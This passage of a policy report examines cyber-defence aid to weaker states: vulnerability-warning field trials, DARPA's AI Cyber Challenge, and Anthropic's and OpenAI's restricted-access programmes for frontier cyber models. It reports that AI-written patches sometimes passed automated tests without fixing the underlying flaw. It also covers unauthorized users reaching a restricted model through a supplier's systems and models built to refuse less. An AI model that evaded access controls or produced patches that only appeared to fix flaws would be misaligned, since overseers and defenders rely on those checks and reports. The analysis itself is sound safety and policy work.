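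In November 2023 Ukraine's government dismissed the head of the agency that led much of the country's cyber defence, along with his deputy, after anti-corruption investigators accused them of involvement in a scheme to embezzle about $1.7 million. The investigators alleged that the agency had bought software at inflated prices between 2020 and 2022. The deputy said he would prove his innocence in court, and the agency said it had followed the law. The accusation concerned Ukrainian public money, not foreign aid, but donors were relying on the same officials.

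Britain's arrangement in Ukraine offers some protection against misuse of funds, because the recipient decides what work it needs but the money goes directly to the security companies. A donor could still overpay its own suppliers, and the arrangement does not change Ukraine's ordinary purchasing system. A government that receives all its cybersecurity services this way may also gain little practice in buying them.

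### After the American aid cuts

Cyber assistance was already slowing when the United States began to cut foreign aid in January 2025. Aspen Digital's *Cyber Defense Assistance and Ukraine* (2025) reports that help for Ukraine had slowed because donors were short of resources and growing tired, although the attacks continued. The slowdown worsened when most USAID programmes ended, because the agency had paid private companies to defend Ukrainian networks. In January 2026 the United States announced that it would leave the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, where donors and recipients coordinate cyber aid.

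Devanny and Laudrain (2026) argue in *Cyber Statecraft and the Middle Ground* that such cuts also harm the donor. They examine Brazil, India and South Africa, which belong to neither the liberal nor the authoritarian camp in cyber diplomacy. These countries want help with development and with securing their own networks, so a liberal donor that withdraws it may strengthen its authoritarian rivals. The argument about influence is plausible, but it does not show that the recipients will suffer more attacks.

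No published study has compared attacks in countries that lost American cyber aid with attacks in similar countries that kept it. Such a study would be difficult because the cuts affected health, policing and other services at the same time. Reported attacks could also fall simply because fewer analysts were looking for them.

Costa Rica was better placed than many recipients to cope with the cuts because it had its own cybersecurity staff and several other donors. In March 2026 it received a first package of equipment for its cyber intelligence and forensic laboratories from a European Union project, according to FIAP's *Costa Rica strengthens its cybersecurity with support from the European Union* (2026). South Korea had trained about 25 officials the previous September, and MICITT had applied for a Korean-backed grant to set up a lasting training scheme. But security software needs constant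 updates, and someone will have to renew the licences that the American package paid for.

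## Field experiments and trials: do weaker defenders fix what they are shown?

Researchers can randomly choose which owners of vulnerable systems to warn, but they cannot withdraw cyber aid from countries at random. A warning is probably the cheapest defensive transfer, since it takes little more than a scan and an email. Several research teams have warned some owners, made others wait, and counted how many in each group fixed the problem.

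A large early trial followed Heartbleed, a flaw in common encryption software that let attackers read parts of a server's memory, including its secret keys. The flaw became public on 7 April 2014, and attackers tried to exploit it within a day. On 24 April, an internet scan still found 588,686 vulnerable machines. More than half were embedded devices, small computers built into other equipment. The researchers left these out of the trial because many of their owners probably had no way to install a fix.

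The researchers split the contacts for the remaining networks into two random halves and emailed warnings to one on 28 April and the other on 7 May. Just before the second mailing, 39.5% of the warned contacts had patched at least one machine on their list, compared with 26.8% of those still waiting. Within a couple of weeks, both halves had reached about 57%. The warnings clearly sped up repairs, but it is unknown whether they raised the final patching rate, because by then everyone had received one.

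Patching one machine is a lenient measure of success, because many owners did only part of the job. Among popular websites that were still vulnerable two days after the announcement, 73% of machines had the patch within a month. But only about 10% of the sites replaced their security certificates, which they needed to do if an attacker had already copied their keys. Of the sites that did replace them, 14% kept the old key, so the new certificate gave them no protection against an attacker who had copied it.

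### What makes a warning work

In 2017, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues warned the owners of about 20,600 websites and kept another 3,934 as a control group until the end of the experiment (*Didn't You Hear Me?*, 2018). Some of the sites exposed their private code history, which can contain passwords. Others ran old versions of WordPress, a program for building websites, that had known flaws. *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024) describes a more recent trial, in which researchers warned hosts about PDF files that lure people into clicking harmful links.

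| Problem | What the researchers counted | Warned | Not warned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | Contacts that had patched at least one machine after eight days | 39.5% | 26.8% | 12.7 points |
| Exposed code history | Sites fixed after six weeks | 24.1% | 13.0% | 11.1 points |
| Old WordPress | Sites fixed after six weeks | 16.5% | 14.2% | 2.3 points |
| Clickbait PDFs | Files no longer online | 29.6% | 6.1% | 23.5 points |

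The difference in repair rates between warned and unwarned sites matters more than the repair rate among warned sites, because some owners would have fixed the problem anyway. The warnings about exposed code produced one extra repair for every nine sites warned, compared with one for about every 43 sites for the WordPress warnings.

Stock and colleagues tried six versions of the email, including a digitally signed one and a friendly one that left out the technical details, and none did significantly better than all the others. A first reminder seemed to help owners with exposed code, but a second did not.

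Stock and colleagues also describe an earlier trial by Li and colleagues (2016), in which more detailed messages led to more repairs but a second round of messages to network operators did not help. Earlier trials also found that warnings worked less well when they went through intermediaries such as national response teams, many of which did not pass them on. This is a problem for donors, who often centre their cyber aid on a national response team. Donors could check whether a team forwards warnings by sending it some and asking the system owners which ones arrived.

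More personal contact helped a little but took a lot of time. Stock and colleagues took sites that had shown no sign of receiving the emails and tried letters, phone calls, web forms, social media and email addresses found by hand. They tried to contact 364 sites, and 19 owners read the report and fixed the flaw. This took about 60 hours, or roughly three hours per repair, not counting postage and calls. None of the 91 owners contacted at an email address found by hand opened the report.

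*Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) tested the stronger measure of quarantining a vulnerable machine until its owner repaired it. A foreign donor has no authority to quarantine a ministry's machines, and disconnecting a hospital could do more harm than the flaw.

### Why most owners did nothing

Many warnings never reached a person. About 15% of the sites in the 2017 trial rejected every email, and spam filters probably stopped many other messages. In one group, the researchers could detect when somebody opened the message, which happened at 10% of the sites that used Google's mail servers and at 37% to 45% of those that used other providers. Emails to "security@" followed by the site's name, which should have been the most useful address, bounced 85% of the time in the first round.

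Even among owners who opened the email, only 15% to 26% read the full report. Some told the researchers that they had never heard of the German university that sent the email, or that a link from a stranger looked like an attempt to steal their password. Security training teaches people to be suspicious of such messages. A donor can avoid the problem by agreeing on a contact and a way to verify messages before it has anything urgent to report.

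Among owners who read the report, about 76% of those with exposed code fixed it, compared with 36% of those with an old WordPress site. The first group probably had more technical skill, since people who use code-tracking software tend to be programmers. The WordPress sites whose owners acted had last published something 60 days earlier on average, compared with 115 days for those whose owners read the report and did nothing. Many of the unrepaired sites may have had nobody looking after them.

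The researchers wrote to 360 owners who had read the report but not fixed their WordPress site, and 15 replied. Six thought a repair was unnecessary, in some cases because they planned to replace the site. Others feared an update would break something, had forgotten, or were not responsible for the content. In a separate survey, 53% of respondents said one person handled security for their site, and 5% said nobody did.

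Web hosting companies could make many repairs themselves, but they often consider it somebody else's job. Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2025), in *Behind the Curtain*, interviewed staff at 24 hosting companies and web agencies in 11 countries. Most knew about vulnerability warnings and handled them routinely. They removed harmful content, such as fake login pages, but left customers to fix flaws in their own websites, because fees were too low and break-ins too common for them to do more. This may be why the warnings about PDFs had the largest effect in the table, since a host only had to delete a file.

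Stivala and colleagues put the usual repair rate after such warnings at 20% to 30% and conclude that it stays low because researchers and hosting companies want different things. A government that rents its servers could change this by requiring repairs in the contract and paying for them.

### What a repair rate measures

The extra repairs that warnings cause directly measure absorptive capacity and correspond to the share *a* in the test for a single transfer. But the same kind of campaign raised the repair rate by 11 percentage points for one flaw and 2 for another, so a donor cannot apply the rate from one trial to a whole country. It would have to report the same flaw to similar agencies and compare their repair rates.

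Recording where each agency gets stuck would also help. An agency that never opens the warning needs a named contact, while one that reads it and does nothing may need a technician or a supplier willing to update the software. Sending a few real warnings would be a cheap way to find this out before choosing a larger transfer. None of these trials looked specifically at ministries or hospitals in weaker states, so repair rates there could be higher or lower than those above.

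Britain has tried to remove several of these obstacles in its own public sector. Its monitoring service scans 6,000 public bodies for about 1,000 types of flaw, tells them how to fix what it finds, and tracks each flaw until it is fixed. The government's *Vulnerability Monitoring Service Authorisation Policy* requires government organisations to allow the scans and advises them to name a contact.

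*Government cuts cyber-attack fix times by 84% and launches new profession* (UK government, February 2026) reports that the median time to fix flaws in the system that directs people to government websites fell from 50 days to 8. For other flaws, it fell from 53 days to 32. These are large improvements, but there was no control group, and other reforms may have contributed. The announcement is also unclear about what these times include. It describes the earlier delay as time in which a weakness could go unnoticed, but its notes say the figures count from the alert.

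In 2026, a related British service run by Netcraft began warning system owners who had not signed up for government alerts. Netcraft's *A Decade of Proactive Protection* (2026) mentions an experimental design for the service but gives no repair rates.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

AI can fix software flaws as well as report them. DARPA, the American military's research agency, tested this in a two-year contest that ended in August 2025. Seven teams built systems that searched widely used open-source programs for flaws and wrote patches for them, working for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 and patched 43, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. The 43 are 80% of the flaws found and 68% of those planted, though DARPA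 describes them as 68% of those identified.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the contest records with the organisers' help and counted 25, of which the systems patched 12.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, but this is not the cost of finding and fixing a flaw, because DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any one of several things as a success, such as proving that a flaw exists or patching it. The presentation gives total spending of $359,000, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws in DARPA's count. The cost per flaw is high partly because seven teams searched the same programs, and a buyer would need only one system. Neither average includes the salaries of the people who built the systems.

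Zhang and colleagues found that, even in systems with high accuracy, 16% to 21% of patches stopped the crash without fixing the underlying flaw or changed how the program worked. They also ran Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming tool, on the same flaws. It produced 53 patches that passed every automatic test, and experts rejected 20 of them. The AI model cost about $120 to use, while checking the patches took a week of expert work. These results come from 2025 models, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. Someone still has to catch the remaining mistakes, and an institution with little absorptive capacity is unlikely to have anyone who can.

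The systems were also unreliable. Three of the seven largely stopped working during the final, and a fourth lost most of its points for patching because of a fault in how it submitted patches. One program needed about a terabyte of disk space, which may have caused two of the breakdowns. The teams included some of the world's best security researchers, so a ministry running the same software should expect similar trouble.

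The contest was also easier than what a ministry faces, because the systems had each program's source code and a ready-made way to build and test it. The organisers did not score five projects that lacked the usual testing tools. A ministry may depend on a twenty-year-old payroll program whose supplier has closed and whose source code nobody can find. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Trail of Bits, which came second, had to build an entirely new system when it began to examine medical devices without source code.

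The organisers had planted the flaws themselves, so they knew that the systems had missed nine. A ministry that receives a list of 54 flaws cannot tell how many were missed and may think that its software is now safe. Its worst weaknesses may also lie outside the code, since a stolen password still works on a patched system. And the contest only required patches that the organisers would accept, so nobody had to install one on a server that a hospital could not switch off.

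DARPA released four of the systems immediately and said the other three would follow, all under open-source licences. This made them available to everyone, including attackers, but weak defenders could not use them as easily as the finalists could. Teams in the final could spend hundreds of dollars on each program and run their systems on many rented computers, whereas Zhang and colleagues point out that small teams need something cheap that runs on one machine.

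After the competition the teams kept using their systems, and by March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Linux and Android. DARPA had paid them $830,000 in extra prizes. Operators of vital infrastructure were much slower to accept help. Theori, the third-placed team, told Cybersecurity Dive that it had agreements with fewer than five of them. Some operators did not understand how the system would work on their networks, some thought their own staff were good enough, and others wanted help but could not get permission. These were mostly American organisations with an American agency making the introductions, so a foreign donor would presumably find it harder to reach such agreements.

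The contest also does not show whether AI helps novices or experts more, because people did none of the work. A novice has more to learn than an expert from a model that explains a flaw and drafts the fix, but is less likely to notice when the fix is wrong. AI could therefore help novices make more repairs but also more bad ones, so a trial that counted only completed repairs would overstate their gain.

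### A trial for AI assistance

A donor could test AI assistance by introducing it to comparable agencies in a random order. Suppose 60 agencies in one or more weaker states agree to take part. All keep receiving ordinary scans and emailed warnings. Fifteen also get AI scanning from the start, with an explanation and a proposed fix for each flaw, and another 15 are added every three months. Between the third and sixth months, 30 agencies have the service and 30 are still waiting.

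Half of the agencies in each wave, chosen at random, should also get a technician to help with repairs. If AI scanning works only where there is a technician, the main problem is fixing flaws rather than finding them. The researchers should hold separate draws for agencies with and without their own security staff, so that both kinds appear in every wave and their gains can be compared.

Making some agencies wait raises an ethical problem. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024) defends warning a control group late, arguing that the delay caused minimal harm and that earlier warnings would have made the results impossible to interpret. This argument is weaker for a hospital with a flaw that criminals are already using. The trial should therefore warn every agency about critical flaws immediately, even if this makes the measured benefit smaller.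 The ad-tech researchers also worried that warned companies would influence unwarned business partners, so agencies that share an IT supplier should join in the same wave.

The main outcome should be how long flaws stay open. An independent team would scan all 60 agencies for the same list of flaws from the start. Otherwise, an agency could look worse just because its AI scanner found more flaws. The team should check again after six months, and experts who do not know which agencies had AI should examine a sample of the repairs.

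A trial with sixty agencies could reliably detect only a large effect. If each agency has 20 flaws on the list, each group of 30 agencies has 600, but repairs within an agency depend on the same staff. If the correlation between those repairs is 0.2, 600 flaws provide about as much information as 125 independent ones. The trial would then have roughly a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 45% in the share of flaws repaired within a month, but only about a one-in-seven chance of detecting a rise to 30%.

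Serious incidents matter more than repair times but are much rarer. If one agency in five suffers an incident each year and AI assistance halves that rate, researchers would need to follow about 235 agencies in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A service as large as Britain's could do this by enrolling public bodies in random order. Most weaker states could not do it alone, but several countries could run the same trial and combine their results.

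Incident reports could mislead in the same way as COVID-19 death counts, since agencies with better tools may record more of their break-ins. Interruptions to public services are harder to overlook. The donor could also hire testers to attack each agency, with its permission, without telling the testers which agencies had AI. The researchers should keep scanning for at least a year after the donor stops paying, to see whether repairs slow down once the technicians leave.

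## Observed use: AI companies' access programmes for cyber defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a programme of restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

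The model found flaws that people and older tools had missed for years. One had been for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another, in the video program FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, many of them in industries such as power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The company was therefore choosing defenders with a very large B in the earlier inequality.

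Anthropic reports these results itself, chooses the members and sells the model, so outsiders cannot check most of the 10,000. Some partners have given more detail. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, but it fixed the flaws it found, which matters more to users than how many there were.

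### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Mozilla employs engineers to maintain Firefox, but volunteers maintain much other open-source software. Anthropic has been scanning that software too. When the model finds a possible flaw, one of six outside security firms usually tries to reproduce it, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the maintainers. The maintainers then have to write and release a fix, and users have to install it.

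The table shows the progress of the findings on two dates. The May figures come from Anthropic's update and from a copy of its dashboard text posted to a mailing list at Openwall (2026). The November figures come from the dashboard itself, where Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
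| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Between the two dates, the share of reports patched doubled, but the backlog nearly tripled because the totals grew by about 21 reports a day and 3 patches a day. At 3 patches a day, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. Some reports will never need a patch, because the flaw isn't real or the maintainers consider it harmless.

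In May, Anthropic said that progress was now limited by checking, reporting and patching flaws rather than by finding them. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. It also said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that figure presumably leaves out flaws that were still unpatched, which would raise it.

Anthropic also had a backlog of unsent reports. By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but maintainers had received reports of only 1,862 of them. Some of the other 4,147 were duplicates or already known, but Anthropic says many were real flaws it had not yet had the capacity to report. This backlog would probably be very valuable to a thief. For each flaw, Anthropic publishes only a hash, a digital fingerprint that lets it prove later what it knew without revealing the flaw now.

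*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from the security company VulnCheck, gives a harsher account. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the company, found only 217 fixes marked in Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws and compared them with all 37,966 findings. That comparison is unfair because the total includes flaws that nobody has told maintainers about, so they cannot fix them. The ledger's count probably also lags behind the dashboard's count of 629, because the ledger withholds most details of a flaw until the period for private repair has ended.

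Garrity also found that the ledger had gained 4,613 entries but only 15 fixes since early September, while the number marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670. He took the duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of the company's own findings. This definition is less alarming for users than Garrity's reading, though it means that the earlier totals counted some flaws twice.

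Attackers are known to have used only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Garrity credits Anthropic with finding. He sees this as evidence that the company exaggerated the danger. It could equally mean that maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers found them, which was the purpose of the project.

To get reports out faster, Anthropic began to move the checking to maintainers. In October it launched a tool that lets them request a scan of their own project and sort through the results. It had already sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). The maintainer of curl, a data transfer program used on a huge range of devices, received 45 reports. VulnCheck counted 34 that curl had published. The project had rejected 19 of these, confirmed six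 as low in severity and not yet assessed the other nine.

Anthropic reports 94.2% accuracy, but that figure covers only the findings that outside firms checked, and it counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers will not fix as correct. About 63% of the reports sent by November had not been checked this way. The case of curl, a single carefully tested program, cannot show how accurate the other reports are, but it does show that the people who receive a wrong report have to deal with it. A ministry with one technician would find that harder than curl's maintainers would.

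### How Anthropic vets defenders

On 6 October 2026 Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which gives vetted users the company's strongest models with fewer of the safeguards that block security work. Anyone can use Anthropic's ordinary models to review code or fix known flaws. The programme is for people whose work the safeguards would otherwise interrupt. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers.

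| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Attacking systems with the owner's permission; writing attack code to test them | The same for critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
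| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Applicants first prove their identity. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work. Organisations must also attest that they use more than a password to log in and replace their access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December, even the lowest tier requires a login method that resists fake login pages, and long-lived keys are no longer allowed.

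Under the rule on keys, the extortion crew that used a stolen key for about three weeks would have lost access within a week unless it could steal the replacement.

Red Team Access requires more of an organisation, which must attest that it does background checks, uses devices it controls and limits outgoing network traffic. It must also show that it tests systems professionally. A security firm can point to a recognised accreditation or to a recent flaw that it was publicly credited with finding. A smaller firm with neither must have at least a year of registration, two certified testers and proof of recent work. A government team must state its size, name its leader, confirm that someone with authority over each system approves the tests, and supply evidence of skill, such as a certificate or an edited test report.

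Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access in depth. Applicants must show that they are authorised to test the systems in question and explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier. A foreign grid operator that wants to join the tier therefore depends on the US government as well as Anthropic, although Anthropic says most operators need only Defense Access.

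Approved access usually takes effect only after an administrator assigns it to particular people or workspaces. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit on users in the upper tiers, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. Some activities are forbidden in every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its discretion when it sees a violation.

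Anthropic keeps data on members' use to look for violations. Organisations already exempt from data retention for certain models can avoid this for internal work, and Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. Data retention is a difficult condition for a ministry because the stored data could describe unrepaired flaws in its own systems.

### Helping clients who never touch the model

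A hospital with no security staff has little use for any of the tiers, but a vetted firm can use the model on its behalf. The firm obtains a tier for its own work, then applies separately to serve clients. It tells Anthropic how the service runs, who operates the model and what clients will receive, and a company officer signs off on the application. The firm's staff then examine the hospital's systems with the model, review the output and hand over a finished report or patch. The hospital never prompts the model or sees its raw output.

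The programme also allows some defensive products that run the model in the background, but it does not yet accept products that let customers send the model their own requests. The permitted products are limited to Defense Access, and Anthropic retains the data.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access poses the greatest danger, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards an attack. Someone who receives only a patch or an alert has much less to work with. *Asymmetry by Design* had suggested giving low-maturity defenders these outputs instead of direct access. This keeps q low but does not ensure that the patch is installed.

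### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, started from a different place. It released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards and relaxed them for people it had vetted. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels as of May:

- The ordinary model, which refuses many requests that could help an attacker.
- The same model with Trusted Access, which lets verified defenders analyse malicious software, confirm flaws and test patches, but still blocks stealing passwords or attacking other people's systems.
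- GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for authorised attack testing, with stronger verification and closer control of accounts.

OpenAI trained the first GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than the public model, and did not intend it to be much more skilled. In June the company released a version that was both more capable and more permissive, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model*.

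Axios also describes a partner programme that OpenAI launched at the same time. Until then, approved organisations had used the cyber models mostly on systems they owned or had permission to test. Security vendors in the new programme could build GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access into the products and services they sold. The programme has a similar purpose to Anthropic's route for serving clients and opened several months earlier.

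Trusted Access is now part of OpenAI's Daybreak programme, which has two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers most defensive work, and Daybreak Red gives approved organisations the specialised models. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that by September OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces, and that partners were announcing more than 35 products and services. These figures measure reach, but the announcement does not report how many flaws the users had fixed, so it gives less evidence about safety than Anthropic's unflattering dashboard does.

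### Narrow or broad release

The companies agreed that many more defenders would eventually need strong models. In June Anthropic estimated that these would include hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers. The companies disagreed about how quickly to give defenders access. In May Anthropic argued that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos Preview, so it would hold back general release until it had built them. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, from August, argues for getting the best models to "trusted defenders everywhere" before attackers use similar abilities at scale.

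A slow release hurts defenders more when what Toner called the adaptation buffer is shorter. Safeguards matter too, because a model that reliably refuses to help with attacks can be given to unvetted users.

Some of Anthropic's own results support broader access. In May it put Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker, publicly available model from around the time of the Glasswing launch, into a tool that businesses could use to scan their own code. Within three weeks they had patched more than 2,100 flaws with it. Open-source maintainers had by then patched 97 of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. The ratio means little, because the two groups of flaws probably differed in difficulty and severity. But Anthropic's explanation, that businesses were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers, plausibly accounts for much of the gap. Mozilla's 271 fixes fit the same explanation. For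 a donor, whether the recipient has the best model may therefore matter less than whether it controls the code and employs someone to change it.

By the autumn, the two approaches had become much more alike. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a public model in the same class as Mythos. Fable 5 blocks security work that has an obvious use in attacks. Anthropic had also offered Defense Access to individuals, with decisions on applications in about two days. OpenAI still reserved its most permissive models for a smaller group.

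### A leak on the first day

Mythos Preview reached some people outside the chosen group despite its narrow release. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum got access on the day Anthropic announced the project. They had used it regularly for two weeks when the story appeared. Two days later, Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks but still had access.

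Bloomberg relied on one anonymous person and documents it had seen. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). If the report is right, stricter vetting of the members would not have helped, because the weakness was on the donor's side. Donors tend to focus on whether the recipient can keep a capability safe and may give less thought to their own contractors.

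According to the reports, people used the model on somebody else's servers and did not copy its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access. But two weeks would have been long enough for a hostile group to do harm. The first unauthorised users happened to be curious rather than criminal, and a donor should not count on the next ones being the same.

No public report describes a vetted defender deliberately using either company's programme to attack somebody. This is only mildly reassuring, because the companies do most of the monitoring and decide what to publish, some members' data is exempt from retention, and the upper tiers have existed for only a few months. Misuse can stay hidden for years, as Project Raven did until insiders talked. Applicants who were honest when they applied can also change employers later, or their governments can choose new surveillance targets.

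### What attackers can already download

How much a leak matters depends on whether attackers could get similar capabilities elsewhere, and these have quickly become more available. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and made its weights public on 4 November. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the model scored 81% on a hacking test, compared with 33% for its predecessor. Moonshot had lowered the score from 90.5% by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data.

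The removal reversed 9.5 points of a 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth. Put another way, it doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%. The first description is probably more useful to a donor, because it shows that a developer trying to limit misuse still released a far better hacking model than its previous one. Much of the skill presumably comes from general programming ability, which no company wants to remove. Someone with the weights could also try to train some of the missing skill back in.

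One test cannot show that K3.1 Pro matches Mythos Preview, because test tasks have known solutions and real networks have staff who may notice an intruder. The 81% result also does not mean that c is 0.81. Still, a freely downloadable model with a high hacking score arrived after five months, which is close to what Anthropic expected. In June it forecast that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

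This greatly weakens the case for denying defenders tools that are no better than K3.1 Pro. Criminals can download that model, so refusing a ministry something similar mainly harms the ministry. There is still a case for protecting the strongest models, because c is lower for capabilities that open models lack. A donor that set its rules in April should therefore review them, and expect to do so every few months.

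Glasswing's record shows why the form of a transfer matters a great deal when the repair rate is low, even if attackers have good models of their own. Suppose a recipient acted on findings as rarely as open-source maintainers had by November, which makes a about 0.12. With the illustrative values used earlier (B of 60, H of 2,000 and a 5% chance of diversion), a downloadable tool would lower risk only if c were above about 0.93. For a monitored service with a 0.5% chance of diversion, the threshold would be about 0.26. The 12% is a running total that should rise as maintainers work through their reports, and it comes from maintainers rather than ministries.

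A weaker state can also download K3.1 Pro itself. It would need suitable computers and people to run them, but it would not have to pass an identity check, get American approval or let a foreign company hold its data. Anthropic and OpenAI now have to compete with that option, so strict conditions on access to their models may push some defenders towards a model that nobody monitors.

### Reaching defenders with few staff

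In September OpenAI committed $1 billion, to be used within six months, to defenders who cannot afford its cyber models. It is starting in the United States with water and electricity companies, state and local governments, small banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* points out that the commitment consists of credits, access and training, not cash.

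OpenAI sets the price of what it gives away, as Microsoft did in Ukraine. Divided among the 2,000 organisations and workspaces OpenAI had approved by September, the total would come to $500,000 each. A small water company could hardly use that much in six months. To spend the total sensibly, OpenAI would have to approve many more defenders, including some that have never employed a security specialist.

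OpenAI has recognised that access alone will not be enough. A pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which shares warnings with thousands of American public bodies and helps them respond to attacks, combines the models with guided training and practical help. The first participants will come from public agencies and water systems, and the pilot aims to help them decide which findings matter and get them repaired. After earlier attacks on American water systems, OpenAI had offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, access and technical help. OpenAI says that teams reviewed code and confirmed fixes without interrupting the water supply, but does not say how many teams accepted the offer or how many flaws they fixed.

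Experience in the older fields suggests this kind of help, but it is being tried in a rich country, through an organisation its members already know. A donor working abroad would often have to go through a national response team, which may not even pass on warnings.

Anthropic's help for open-source maintainers also consists mostly of credits. Its Defender Advantage Fund, announced in August, offers $35 million in credits to organisations that help maintainers patch serious flaws, automate the work, or protect projects against whole classes of attack. It began with a few large pilot grants. The fund brought Anthropic's total commitment to up to $139 million, including the original $100 million in credits and $4 million in donations. Only the donations, about 3% of the total, were money that maintainers' organisations could spend on salaries. Credits can pay for a model to draft patches or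 sort through reports, but not for a volunteer's time to check the results.

Weaker states can benefit from these programmes without joining one. Anthropic's published list includes a high-severity flaw in DHIS2, free software from the University of Oslo that health ministries in dozens of poorer countries use to collect patient and disease data. Each ministry still has to install the new version, and Anthropic's count of patches covers only their release by developers, not their installation.

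## Which countries have been offered AI defences, and on what terms

The patch for DHIS2 is free to every health ministry that uses the program, but the models that find such flaws have reached far fewer countries. When Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing in June 2026, it said they were based in more than 15 countries but did not say which. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reports that the Financial Times, citing one person familiar with the matter, named 14: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. The World Bank classifies India as lower-middle-income and the other 13 as high-income.

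The list is incomplete, since at least one more country must have had a member even if the United States counts towards the total. It also understates how many countries benefit, because most of the new members supply critical infrastructure to other countries and many maintain software that foreign governments use. A Swedish supplier could fix a flaw that would have let criminals into the systems of a water company in Senegal. But Senegal has no say in which software the supplier examines, and nobody will look at a program that only Senegalese ministries use.

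Any offers to governments in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia have received much less publicity than those to Europe. Defenders in these three regions can apply to Anthropic's verification programme if the company offers its services in their country.

### How the European Union got access

OpenAI offered its cyber model to the European Commission in May. IAPP quotes an OpenAI executive as saying the aim was to make sure Europe's institutions and utilities were "properly defended". Anthropic followed at the end of the month. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the company would admit ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to Glasswing.

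The two sides then had to agree on terms. According to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, one question was how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model. Ding found the same fear of exposure in the history of warhead locks, but here it arose between allies. The Next Web reported that the standoff had already led the bank BNP Paribas and the French AI company Mistral to start developing a European alternative.

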